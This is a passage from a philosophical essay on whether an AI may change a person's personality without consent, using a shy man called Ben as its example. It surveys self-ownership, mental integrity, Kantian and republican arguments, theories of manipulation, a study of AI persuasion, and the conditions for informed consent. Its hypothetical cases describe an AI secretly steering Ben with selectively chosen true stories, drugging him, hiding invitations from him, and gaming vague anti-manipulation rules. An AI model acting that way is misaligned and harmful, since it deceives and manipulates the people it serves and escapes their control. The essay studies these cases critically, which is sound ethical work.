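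G. A. Cohen, Nozick's best-known critic on this subject, doubted that ownership explains the intuitions people use to support it. Most of us would be horrified by a lottery in which the state took one eye from some sighted people to give to the blind. He imagined a world where everyone is born with empty sockets and the state fits each baby with a pair of eyes that remain state property. If a lottery later took one back from a grown woman, we would object about as strongly, although the eye was never hers. Cohen concluded that we object to the severe intrusion into someone's life, rather than to a violation of ownership. This would still condemn an unwanted brain implant, but it might not condemn the small dose, which isn't a severe intrusion.

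A defender of self-ownership can answer that owners object to mild intrusions too. If a neighbour repaints your front door a nicer colour while you are away, you have a complaint even though your life goes on much as before. Cohen's example shows that severity can make an intrusion wrong even where there is no ownership, but not that ownership never matters.

The larger difficulty is that ownership involves much more than a right to exclude others. Owners can sell what they own, and Nozick accepted that people could sell themselves into slavery. He also thought that nobody may force self-owners to help the needy. Someone who dislikes these implications can keep only the right to exclude others. But then "Ben owns his mind" means little more than that nobody may alter it without his permission, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

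If the argument works, it is a strong objection to the small dose. Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, so he would not have let a small gain in Ben's happiness justify infringing one.

### From the body to the mind

It may be easier to start from the right to bodily integrity, which most people accept, and ask whether they can consistently deny a similar right over the mind. Douglas and Forsberg develop three rationales for a legal right of this kind, though they say they are not convinced that the case succeeds overall. Whether the law should recognise such a right is a separate question from whether people have a moral one, but much of what they say bears on both.

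One argument for such a right rests on intuitions about two cases. In the first, a barista notices that a regular customer looks a little down and secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, a barista notices that a customer looks wheezy and secretly gives him a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe more easily for a few hours. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same extent, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference.

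Another argument for this right is based on consistency. People defend the right to bodily integrity by appealing to self-ownership, personal sovereignty or an interest in controlling one's own life, and each of these seems to support a right over the mind at least as well.

They then consider technology that can alter a mind without touching the body, which the right to bodily integrity may not protect against. For example, a housemate with the right equipment could creep into your room after you had run a half-marathon and dull the pain in your leg with magnets held just above your scalp.

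Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, develops the first rationale into a more careful argument for a moral right. He starts with a case that seems wrong and eliminates possible explanations one at a time to see what remains. In the case, your housemate Lucien has been feeling gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and stimulate the mood centres of his brain for a few minutes, which significantly lifts his mood for a week and has no other effects. Douglas thinks you have wronged him. The obvious explanation, that you gave him no chance to refuse, is incomplete, because complimenting a stranger on his clothes also alters his mental state without giving him that chance, yet doesn't wrong him. So a right to refuse must depend on some deeper right, which Douglas tries to find by varying the case.

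| Variation on Lucien's case | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| A tumour causes the gloom, and Lucien could not have controlled it anyway | You reduced his control over himself |
| A malicious barista has been drugging Lucien, and this causes all of his gloom | You made his mood more the product of other people's interference |
| The gloom occurs only in drug-induced dreams that he never remembers, and you make them slightly less gloomy | You interfered with his autonomous or rational thought |
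| You change his brain to the same extent, but with no effect on his mind | Interference with his body is the whole wrong |

Douglas thinks you still wrong Lucien in the first three variations. In the last, you seem to wrong him less seriously or in a different way, although the effect on his body is similar, because his mind is no longer affected. Douglas infers that Lucien has a right against mental interference, since no other explanation he considers covers all of the cases.

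The tumour case also counts against the common view that mental integrity is a form of control. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) collects several definitions of this kind, including one on which mental integrity is a person's "mastery" of his mental states. Lucien had no mastery of his gloom, so you could not have taken that mastery away.

Critics could question the dream case, in which you make Lucien's dream slightly more pleasant and he forgets it at once. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with this can explain the earlier cases by Lucien's right to control his waking thoughts. Douglas expects that most people will still think it was not your place to change the dream. He also admits that he has not said why we have the right he proposes, only that it explains our judgments. This gap matters, but most people are equally sure of the right to bodily integrity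 without agreeing about its basis.

A broad right might also forbid too much. Douglas exempts trivial interference, and at first he counts only changes produced by purely physical means, such as drugs and electrodes. He then describes playing a buzzing sound to the sleeping Lucien, who associates it with good news and feels better in his dream. The sound works through a mental process, but playing it seems wrong in much the same way. Yet if the right covers all influences that bypass a person's reasoning, it may forbid wearing perfume on a date. A defender of the right therefore has to say which influences count as modifying a person, and also where the mind ends. Some philosophers think that a person's diary or phone can be part of his mind, in which case an AI that rearranged Ben's calendar might be interfering with his mind as well as his schedule. Douglas would rather accept this than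 give up the right, though he also suggests that the right might cover only the part of the mind inside the head.

The small dose falls within even the narrow version, because it is a drug and its effect on Ben is at least as significant as a week's better mood. How badly it wrongs him is less clear. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short blog piece on his book, suggests that this may depend on how important the altered mental state was. A state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person identifies with it. If Ben thinks of himself as a quiet man and likes that, a slight change to his reserve could matter more than a larger change to his taste in biscuits. Douglas is unsure whether to count knock-on effects, so it isn't clear whether the dose would be worse if Ben's new ease with strangers led him to take up amateur dramatics.

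### Treating a choice as a means

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems should learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it, so that the systems have an incentive to ask. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, accepts much of this but objects to Russell's preferred model of people, in which they want their preferences over whole future lives to be satisfied. She prefers Immanuel Kant's model, in which people can set ends for themselves for reasons, including moral ones. Kant holds that this capacity is the basis of people's rights and that others must never treat it merely as a means.

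Wright's example is a patient who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would serve her overall good. An AI that models her as a maximiser of preferences has to regard her refusal as a mistake. It may conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly prefers not to be manipulated, it will treat her at best like a child who won't take her medicine. It would help her with her fear so that she took the treatment without protest, and value her choice only as a means to her good. A Kantian AI would respect her refusal first, and only then help her overcome her fear.

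We can state the argument in terms of Ben:

1. Ben can decide for himself what to pursue, and nobody may treat this capacity merely as a means.
2. An AI that alters Ben so that he will choose what it thinks is good for him treats the capacity merely as a means.
3. So such an AI wrongs Ben, even if its opinion about what is good for him is correct.

This fits the larger change to Ben very well. If an AI keeps influencing him until he is glad to accept invitations, it has produced his agreement in order to raise its score, and that agreement no longer limits what the AI may do.

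The small dose is harder for a Kantian to object to. Kant located a person's dignity in his rational will, and shyness is not part of the will. It is closer to what Kant called inclination, which the will makes decisions about. Ben can set ends just as well after the dose, perhaps better if shyness was getting in his way. The dose may therefore seem to harm nothing Kant wanted to protect.

The best reply is that the AI can disrespect Ben's capacity without damaging it. Other Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, have emphasised that someone who deceives you makes it impossible for you to agree to what he is doing, because you don't know what it is. The AI has done this to Ben. He might have wanted to be more at ease with strangers, or he might have valued his caution, but the AI decided for him without his knowledge. On this view, the dose is wrong mainly because it is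 secret. If the AI told Ben about the drug and then forced him to take it, a Kantian would object to the force instead.

Wright sees nothing wrong with helping someone overcome a fear. But Wright's patient wants to be well, so the help serves a goal she already has. Ben hasn't made being outgoing a goal, so the AI can't present the dose as help with something he was already trying to do.

### Ben as sovereign

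In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg compared a person's authority over himself to a state's authority over its territory. He argued that a competent adult who doesn't wrong others has sole authority over a domain that includes his body and his central choices about how to live. An outsider who makes one of these decisions for him usurps that authority, even if the decision is good. A foreign government that took over another country's ports would likewise usurp that country's authority, even if it ran them better.

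This kind of sovereignty does not come in degrees. A foreign patrol that lands on a beach without permission violates a country's sovereignty even if it only picks up litter and leaves within an hour. So on Feinberg's view, the small dose infringes Ben's authority just as a brain implant would, though the implant may be much worse in other ways.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes sovereignty from *nonalienation*, another concern that people call autonomy. Roughly, a person's life is nonalienated when it fits his own deep commitments. Suppose Ben cares deeply about being kind to newcomers but is too shy to speak to them. The small dose would bring his life closer to his commitments, but it would still violate his sovereignty because the decision was his to make. If he instead values reserve for its own sake, the dose would go against both his sovereignty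 and his commitments. An AI that cared only about nonalienation might therefore approve of the dose in the first case and refuse to give it in the second.

One can ask why Ben has this authority. Ripstein says that your decisions about your body and property determine what others may do, rather than indicating what they have independent reason to do. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, replies that this authority still needs a justification, as a government's does. He points out that people can make unwise decisions about what is theirs, such as having a giant squid tattooed across their face in their early twenties. Ripstein might reply that such a decision still binds everyone else. Gardner agrees that this is possible, but thinks the wisdom of people's decisions may still matter to whether a whole system of personal authority is legitimate.

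Someone who takes sovereignty as basic can reply that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that "it's his life" is as good a stopping point as "it would make him happier". Both sides can say this, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the right.

### Power that the AI never uses

The arguments so far object to something the AI does, but Philip Pettit's work on freedom suggests that Ben could have a complaint even if the AI does nothing. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives an order, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave depends on his continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, without effective checks.

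Applying this to AI requires only two premises. The first is that people have a claim not to be under anyone's unchecked power to interfere with their choices. The second is that an AI able to remake anyone's personality whenever it liked would have that power. If both are true, such an AI already wrongs Ben, or its owners do, even if it always chooses to leave him alone. Its power would also be worse than a master's in one respect, because a slave can resent his master privately, while this AI could remove the resentment.

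Critics of Pettit reply that unused power is everywhere. Ben's twelve relatives and neighbours could overpower him any evening if they all agreed to, and no law could make this physically impossible. If the mere possibility is domination, everyone dominates everyone else and nobody can ever be free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think people's freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, Ben has lost very little freedom if the AI is extremely unlikely to touch him.

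I think Pettit's side has a decent reply if we consider what would happen if somebody tried. Twelve neighbours would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. One of them might warn Ben, and the police could arrest the rest. An AI that manages everyone's calendars and messages would not need anyone's agreement, and Ben might never notice. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, and designers can affect it. They could deny the AI the means of changing people, log what it does where outsiders can check, and let Ben stop using it without losing touch with his family.

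On Pettit's argument, the small dose matters mostly as evidence that the AI can do this sort of thing. Being able to reverse it helps Ben little if the AI keeps the second dose and he doesn't know he took the first. His agreement to one dose wouldn't solve the problem either, because the AI could still give him another without asking. He needs control over the AI. But domination can't fully explain what is wrong with unconsented changes, because a passing stranger who dosed Ben once and could never do it again would wrong him without having much power over him.

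### If rights rest on interests

Anyone who doubts that rights are basic will ask what they are for. A popular answer, developed by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that a person has a right when one of his interests is important enough to put others under a duty. But if Ben's right exists to serve his interests, and the small dose serves them better than leaving him alone, it is not clear why the AI should respect the right, which would seem to reduce to welfare.

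Defenders of self-ownership and of Feinberg's sovereignty can deny that the right rests on interests. Those who accept that it does have two replies. The more cautious is that a rule can serve people's interests without serving them every time. Douglas and Forsberg note that a right against infringements of bodily integrity can be a good way to protect autonomy if such infringements tend to reduce it, even if they do not always do so. Gardner makes a similar case for property. Owners leave good houses empty and ruin farmland, but giving them wide authority may still lead to better use of things than the alternatives do, much as democracy may be the least bad way to limit foolish government.

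Gardner recognises that this reply depends on how good the alternatives are. He thinks that, other things being equal, it is time to change a system of authority when it stops producing better conduct than its rivals. So this defence of Ben's right, like Mill's argument from knowledge, gets weaker as AI improves.

The other reply is that making his own decisions is part of what is good for Ben. Enoch holds a view of this kind and uses it to explain why consent matters. Gardner adds that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely. An AI can't satisfy Ben's interest in making his own decisions by deciding well for him, just as it can't satisfy someone's wish to climb a mountain by flying him to the top.

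This is the better reply, though a large enough benefit could still outweigh the interest in deciding. A right based on that interest forbids the small dose, because being slightly happier is not worth losing the decision, but it might permit a secret cure for years of misery. People who would also forbid the cure need a right that doesn't rest on his interests, or one that rests on them but still holds in cases where violating it would serve them better.

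### If Ben is glad afterwards

Suppose Ben finds out about the small dose a year later and says he is glad. He can be glad about the result and still have a complaint about how someone brought it about. In an example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The man is very glad he wasn't on it, but the airline still wronged him.

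Ben may also forgive the AI's owners, and people forgive only when they think they were wronged. If he decided not to ask for an apology or compensation, he would release the owners from what they now owe him, but they would still have put the drug in his tea without his permission.

Ben's gladness is also weaker evidence of benefit than the passenger's, because the drug helped to produce the feelings by which Ben judges it, whereas the crash did not change what the passenger cared about. The small dose distorts his judgment only slightly, so his opinion may still be quite good evidence that he benefited. It is harder to say whether later approval can ever stand in for consent, and the answer might depend on whether Ben already wanted to change.

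### Changes large enough to replace the person

A change might be so large that Ben no longer exists to be glad of it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through such things as memories, intentions and character, and that this comes in degrees. He imagined a range of operations in which scientists replace more and more of someone's cells, until the result is a copy of Greta Garbo at thirty. The patient clearly survives the smallest replacement and clearly doesn't survive the largest, but Parfit did not think there had to be a sharp line between them.

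Becoming outgoing would leave Ben near the safe end of this range. He would still remember his childhood, speak the same languages and love his sister. But an AI might also change his loyalties, interests and many of his memories, because each change satisfied somebody's preference. If it went far enough, it would be closer to killing Ben than to improving him. The new man's happiness would not benefit Ben, and his approval would not be Ben's. Reversing the changes would no longer be a simple remedy either, because it would mean getting rid of the new man, who might want to go on existing.

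Jeff McMahan disagrees with Parfit about identity. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argued that a person continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness. On this view, Ben survives any change of personality that leaves that capacity in place. But McMahan also thinks that the weaker your psychological ties to your own future are, the less reason you have now to care about it. So Ben could survive a change and still have less reason, beforehand, to care about the life that follows.

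This could reverse the result of a benefit test. When we scored each of Ben's lives by the desires he has while living it, the quiet life got 8 and the outgoing life got 9. Suppose the change would weaken his ties to his future by a fifth, compared with growing older. The outgoing life is then worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 to Ben now, which is less than 8. The discount for the small dose would be close to zero, because he would be almost the same man.

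## Which influences count as modifying a person

If Ben has a right not to be modified without his permission, someone has to define what counts as modifying him. Ordinary conversation changes people all the time. Ben might come to like a director's work after his sister recommends a film, or vote differently after a friend describes a badly run care home. Requiring consent for all of this would make normal life impossible and stop an AI from answering most questions.

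### Drugs and talk

The simplest rule is that physical influences on the brain need permission and talk does not. This rule correctly forbids the drug in Ben's tea and permits a leaflet on the benefits of friendship. But it also permits months of secret steering through conversation, which could change Ben as much as the drug would. Taken literally, it also forbids his mother from cooking him a good breakfast to improve his mood without his permission.

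In a talk on cognitive enhancement, the philosopher Neil Levy defends what he calls the parity principle, that the morality of changing a mind depends only on the effects on the person, not on the means. Bublitz and Merkel object that direct interventions such as drugs bypass people's psychological capacities, so people have less control over the resulting states, and those states reflect less of who they are. Levy replies that indirect influences, which people do process psychologically, can damage control just as much. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

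Heinrichs (2017) examines the strong and weak versions of Levy's ethical parity principle in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*. The strong version relies on the idea that a forgetful man's notebook can literally be part of his mind, so that altering it is morally on a par with altering his brain, other things being equal. Heinrichs points out that this follows only if every part of a mind has the same moral value. We would then have to say that covering the paper on which someone is doing sums is as bad as disabling the relevant part of his brain with magnetic pulses, which is hard to believe. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

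On the weak version, changing someone's surroundings is as problematic as changing his brain exactly to the extent that our reasons for objecting to the brain change also apply to it. This version is more useful because we can check the reasons one by one. A secret drug might damage Ben's liver, and secret steering won't. But neither gives him a chance to notice what is happening and resist it.

### Getting round someone's reasoning

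Perhaps the AI may influence Ben only through his reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews philosophers' attempts to make this idea precise. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason altogether covers subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it working, but it misses guilt trips, because someone who feels guilty about staying at home still thinks about whether to go out. If manipulation instead includes every non-rational influence, then showing someone a graphic photograph of a smoker's lungs counts as manipulation, and so does dressing up for a job interview.

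Robert Noggle has proposed that manipulation is closer to trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards, for example by getting them to believe something false or dwell on what hardly matters. Suppose the AI knows of 100 shy people who made themselves go out more, of whom 60 were glad and 40 regretted it. Over three months it tells Ben six of their stories, all true and all from people who were glad. Ben reasonably concludes that nearly everyone like him is glad. The AI has tricked him without bypassing his reasoning, since the plan depends on his reasoning well from a rigged sample.

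Supporters of this account disagree about who sets the standards. Some, including Noggle, think influence is manipulative only if the manipulator is trying to induce a state they regard as faulty. An AI convinced that Ben ought to like company could then instil the liking directly without manipulating him, because it would believe it was correcting him. Others think the new state must actually be faulty. But then we can't tell whether instilling the liking was manipulative until we have decided whether quiet evenings are good for Ben, which is what he and his family disagree about.

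The trickery account also doesn't cover plain pressure. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. The AI could use Ben's mother's disappointment in much the same way without deceiving anybody. Several philosophers therefore count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

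### When argument works too well

So far, an AI that openly gives Ben good reasons doesn't seem to be modifying him. The evidence that is hardest for this view to explain comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell participants which it was, and they instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

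The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

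The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only matched debaters who had returned for extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner was making things up.

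Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little support. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, regardless of its content. If either of the first two explanations is right, the participants were weighing reasons, although some of those reasons were false. If the third is right, the AI was exploiting a mental shortcut. The human persuaders showed the same pattern, so a debater who talks fast may exploit that shortcut too.

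An influence that takes the form of an argument can still count as modifying a person. It also matters whether the listener can check the claims, and whether he would think differently if they turned out to be false. Human persuaders are slow enough to leave some time for this. An AI that sends Ben 37 claims about loneliness within a few minutes has given him reasons, but too quickly for him to check them. Slowing down would help, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from lying.

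The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. One such conversation therefore causes little lasting change, and a view about policy is probably easier to shift than a temperament. But Ben talks to his AI most days, and the study did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

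### Hidden and unintended influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers secret steering well, but it leaves out the teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what is going on. It also includes some kind acts that few people would mind, such as a friend guessing that you are sad and suggesting a cheerful film without saying why.

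It is also unclear what the person has to know. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. Ben knows he is talking to an AI and that his family use it too. He doesn't know that it is acting on their wish for him to be different, and this seems the most important thing to tell him, more so than the details of its training.

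Another option is to count only the changes the AI is trying to bring about. If Ben asks for help finding a job, and the noisy office he ends up in slowly makes him chattier, the AI has not deliberately steered him. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why purpose matters. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately bumping a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, the AI can't excuse steering Ben by pointing out that anything it says will influence him somehow.

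But a rule against intended change would not cover a recommender that makes a million people angrier because angry people click more, if nothing in the system amounts to a plan to anger them. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an *incentive* from an *intent*. A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise its score in training. It has an intent if we can understand it as planning the change because the change serves its objective. Ben's AI clearly has an incentive, since changing him thoroughly enough lets it satisfy thirteen wishes instead of twelve. Whether it has an intent is harder to establish, because researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

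Forbidding all intended influence would rule out a program that teaches mathematics, since its purpose is to change what students believe. It makes more sense for a rule about consent to cover both the changes an AI aims at and those its developers could have foreseen, because the person affected has to live with the result in either case.

### How large, how lasting and how important

A rule can exempt ordinary conversation by ignoring small changes, such as a compliment that lifts Ben's mood until lunch, but it must also limit the total change to cover slow ones. Suppose the only limit is that an AI may raise Ben's sociability by at most one point out of 100 in any conversation. By adding 0.3 points a day, the AI could raise it by 27 points in 90 days without coming near the limit.

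Permanence and reversibility also matter, but mainly because they affect how serious a change is. The small dose in Ben's tea still seemed to wrong him, even though a second dose would have undone its effect. Reversibility can also protect people less than it appears to. A man who has come to love company could perhaps learn to be reserved again, but he is unlikely to ask for help doing so.

The importance of the trait raises a similar problem. It seems right that an AI should take more care with Ben's reserve than with his taste in coffee, but secretly giving him a craving for one brand of coffee would still be tampering with him. And if Ben loses his faith after a friend argues openly with him about religion, the friend has done nothing wrong, even though something central to Ben's life has changed. We can judge how much is at stake from the size and importance of a change, but we also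 need to know how it came about.

### Compared with what?

To say how much an AI has changed someone, we need a *baseline*, the course that the person's traits and preferences would have taken without the AI. Suppose Ben scores 30 out of 100 for sociability today and will score 50 in a year if the AI keeps steering him, a gain of 20 points. He has just started a job that would have raised his score to 36 anyway, so perhaps the AI is responsible for only 14 of those points. And if his family had not had an AI to influence him, his sister might have called every week and raised his score to 45, which would leave the AI responsible for only 5.

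Carroll and colleagues explain why we can't avoid these guesses by comparing Ben with how he is today. That comparison treats any significant change as harmful, but people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when someone reads the news and becomes better informed. Some researchers instead try to estimate people's "natural shifts", the changes they would undergo without the system. For a social media feed, "without the system" could mean a feed in random order, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no social media at all. The estimate depends on which of these is used. The natural course may also be bad, for example if someone was already drifting toward political extremism.

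This gets worse as AI spreads. At first, researchers could compare Ben with similar men who don't use the system. Once it is everywhere, it also affects those men through their employers, friends and newspapers. Records from before AI describe a world with different jobs and ways of meeting people. The question of what Ben would have been like without AI may then have no more of a definite answer than what he would have been like without electricity. Researchers could still ask narrower questions, such as what he would have been like if the AI had never mentioned parties.

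Under this baseline, an AI can also modify Ben by keeping him the same. Suppose it has recorded that he likes quiet evenings, and it hides his new colleagues' invitations from him to protect that preference. He still scores 30 at the end of the year, but he would have reached 36 if the AI had left him alone.

### Staying able to change course

In her sequence *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are better, which is hard to judge when the change also alters the person's standards.

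Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley, who had no view about jazz, watches a stream of videos selected by a recommender and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not, although both end up loving jazz. Ammann attributes the difference to how far each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. She places Finley in between, because nobody forced him to watch, but the recommender served a company's interests and may have made it harder for him to stop and reflect.

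This seems more promising than a rule about drugs or a limit on size. It explains why a volunteer for three months of coaching is in a better position than Ben, even if the same program talks to both. It also explains why it isn't enough that the change could in principle be reversed. Ben needs to know that the process is under way and be able to stop it while he still might want to.

One reader objected that people sometimes have good reason to make changes they can't interrupt, just as it can be sensible to cross a bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann found this somewhat persuasive, and accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out a change that was good from several points of view. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, for example, unless each person could somehow back out of the process. But she thought that giving up the criterion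 risked much worse outcomes. An intermediate position would let Ben commit in advance to a process he can't stop, if he understood that he wouldn't be able to stop it.

### Whether an AI could use the distinction

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any of this can be made precise enough to build into a very capable AI. He thinks our idea of manipulation depends on an intuitive picture of free will, in which we explain a person's actions by his desires and look no further back. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But people's desires have causes too, including their upbringing, their hormones and things they heard that day. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something may have come from a friend who loves jazz. An AI that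 understood Ben extremely well would see all of his wishes as predictable effects of earlier causes, many of which it could influence, and might find no natural point at which his own choices begin.

Byrnes considers several replacements. One is to compare what a person wants with what he would have wanted had the AI done nothing, but even learning a true fact can change what someone wants. Another is to compare it with what he would want after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at anything so abstract. The option closest to our intuitions is an AI that informs people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes objects that a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. An explainer who notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach is working to change the listener's beliefs, which often changes his desires as well.

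The remaining option is to rely on human judgment. An AI could learn which interactions people regard as helpful and which they regard as manipulative, and avoid the manipulative ones. But people call much the same behaviour "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it. An AI with other goals could gradually change what they like, and might sincerely classify everything it did as good advice.

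One commenter suspected that a precise notion exists anyway. They argued that a general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and would fail if the process working on one part kept overwriting the goals of the others. So any such system must contain a working rule against interference, which we might be able to find and copy. Byrnes replied that people don't have such separate processes, but keep the larger goal in mind while working on the smaller one. The commenter admitted that we can't tell from the argument what the rule would be.

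Byrnes's argument concerns an AI design modelled loosely on the human brain, and it doesn't show that people can't tell Daniel's case from Elsa's. The distinction doesn't require desires to be uncaused. Daniel's love of jazz had causes, but he would probably have given up on jazz if the concerts had kept boring him, whereas the cult would have kept working on Elsa until she gave in. Courts use vague terms like "reasonable care" every day, but a powerful AI with a reason to change people would search for whatever a vague rule fails to forbid. Byrnes is right that nobody has yet written a rule that would withstand that search.

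### The three ways of changing Ben

Suppose the AI changes Ben without asking him. It might secretly steer him, put a drug in his tea every day to make him more sociable, or adjust a device that surgeons implanted for another purpose.

| Criterion | Steering | Drug | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts physically on the brain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goes round his reasoning | Partly, by rigging what it works on | Yes | Yes |
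| Hidden from him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI aims at the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How he could undo it | Hard, with no single cause to remove | Stop the drug, if he knows about it | Restore the old setting, if he knows about it |
| Affects an important trait | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first criterion clearly permits steering, and Levy's arguments weaken that criterion most. Steering may also be the hardest of the three influences for Ben to deal with afterwards. If he learned about the drug, he could pour away the tea and see what he was like in a month. If he learned about the conversations, he would have to work out, quite possibly with the AI's help, which of his new opinions about parties he would have reached anyway.

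The AI could use any of the three means openly. It might say that his family would like him to be more outgoing, that it has some ideas, including a drug and some coaching, and that it will drop the subject if he prefers. If he asks what happened to other shy people who tried, it should tell him about the 40 who regretted it as well as the 60 who were glad. An honest answer might change his mind and lead him to go out more, but the AI would not need his permission to give it. The drug and the device would need his consent because they would keep changing him whatever he thought of the reasons. Daily coaching would also need his consent because, unlike a single honest answer, it aims at a lasting change.

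## What makes consent valid, and how a powerful AI can undermine it

If the AI openly offers Ben the drug or the coaching and he says yes, his consent might still be invalid. He could be drunk, or think he is agreeing to restaurant tips, or fear that his mother will stop speaking to him if he refuses. Doctors and medical researchers have worked out conditions for valid consent, but mainly with treatments in mind that leave a patient's values alone. Some of these conditions work less well when the treatment changes what the patient wants.

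### The conditions in medicine

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it by intentionally authorising a professional to carry out a plan, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. An encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, breaks this down into seven elements, one of which is a recommendation from the professional. Medical research adds a right to withdraw later. For Ben, the main conditions would be these:

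| Condition | What it requires | How Ben's yes could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | He can follow the information and reach a decision | He answers while drunk |
| Disclosure | The AI tells him whatever would matter to his decision | It leaves out the shy people who regretted changing |
| Understanding | He grasps what it has told him | He thinks the drug is a vitamin |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or manipulates him | His mother threatens to cancel Christmas |
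| Authorisation | He gives permission, and doesn't just give in | He stops objecting because he expects the AI to go ahead anyway |
| Withdrawal | He can stop later | Removing the device costs more than he earns in a year |

Faden and Beauchamp call competence a gatekeeping concept. Competent people make their own decisions, while others may decide for people who are not competent. This gives an AI that disagrees with Ben an easy way to override him. If it treats his refusal as a sign that he can't think clearly about parties, it will judge him competent only when he agrees.

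They also distinguish understanding *that* you are authorising something from understanding *what* you are authorising. If the AI asks "Shall we make your weekends more fun?" during a chat about films, Ben may type "sure" without realising he has authorised anything. Or he may know he has signed up for coaching, but not that it aims to change his temperament or that his family asked for it.

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of the same book, distinguishes autonomous authorisation from consent under institutional rules. Ben may have ticked a box for "personalised wellbeing support" when he installed the AI, which may count as consent to coaching under the company's rules, but he still hasn't authorised anyone to make him outgoing. Conversely, a fifteen-year-old who fully understands an operation might authorise it, but this wouldn't count as consent under hospital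 rules that require a parent's signature.

### Whether ignorance makes a decision less autonomous

Faden and Beauchamp hold that people who act on false beliefs about relevant matters act less than fully autonomously. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, disagrees. His example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from cartoons and believes they are about the size of chipmunks. When he sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Seamus is badly wrong, but Taylor thinks he still directed himself to make the call, because whether someone directs himself depends on facts about him rather than on the actual size of raccoons.

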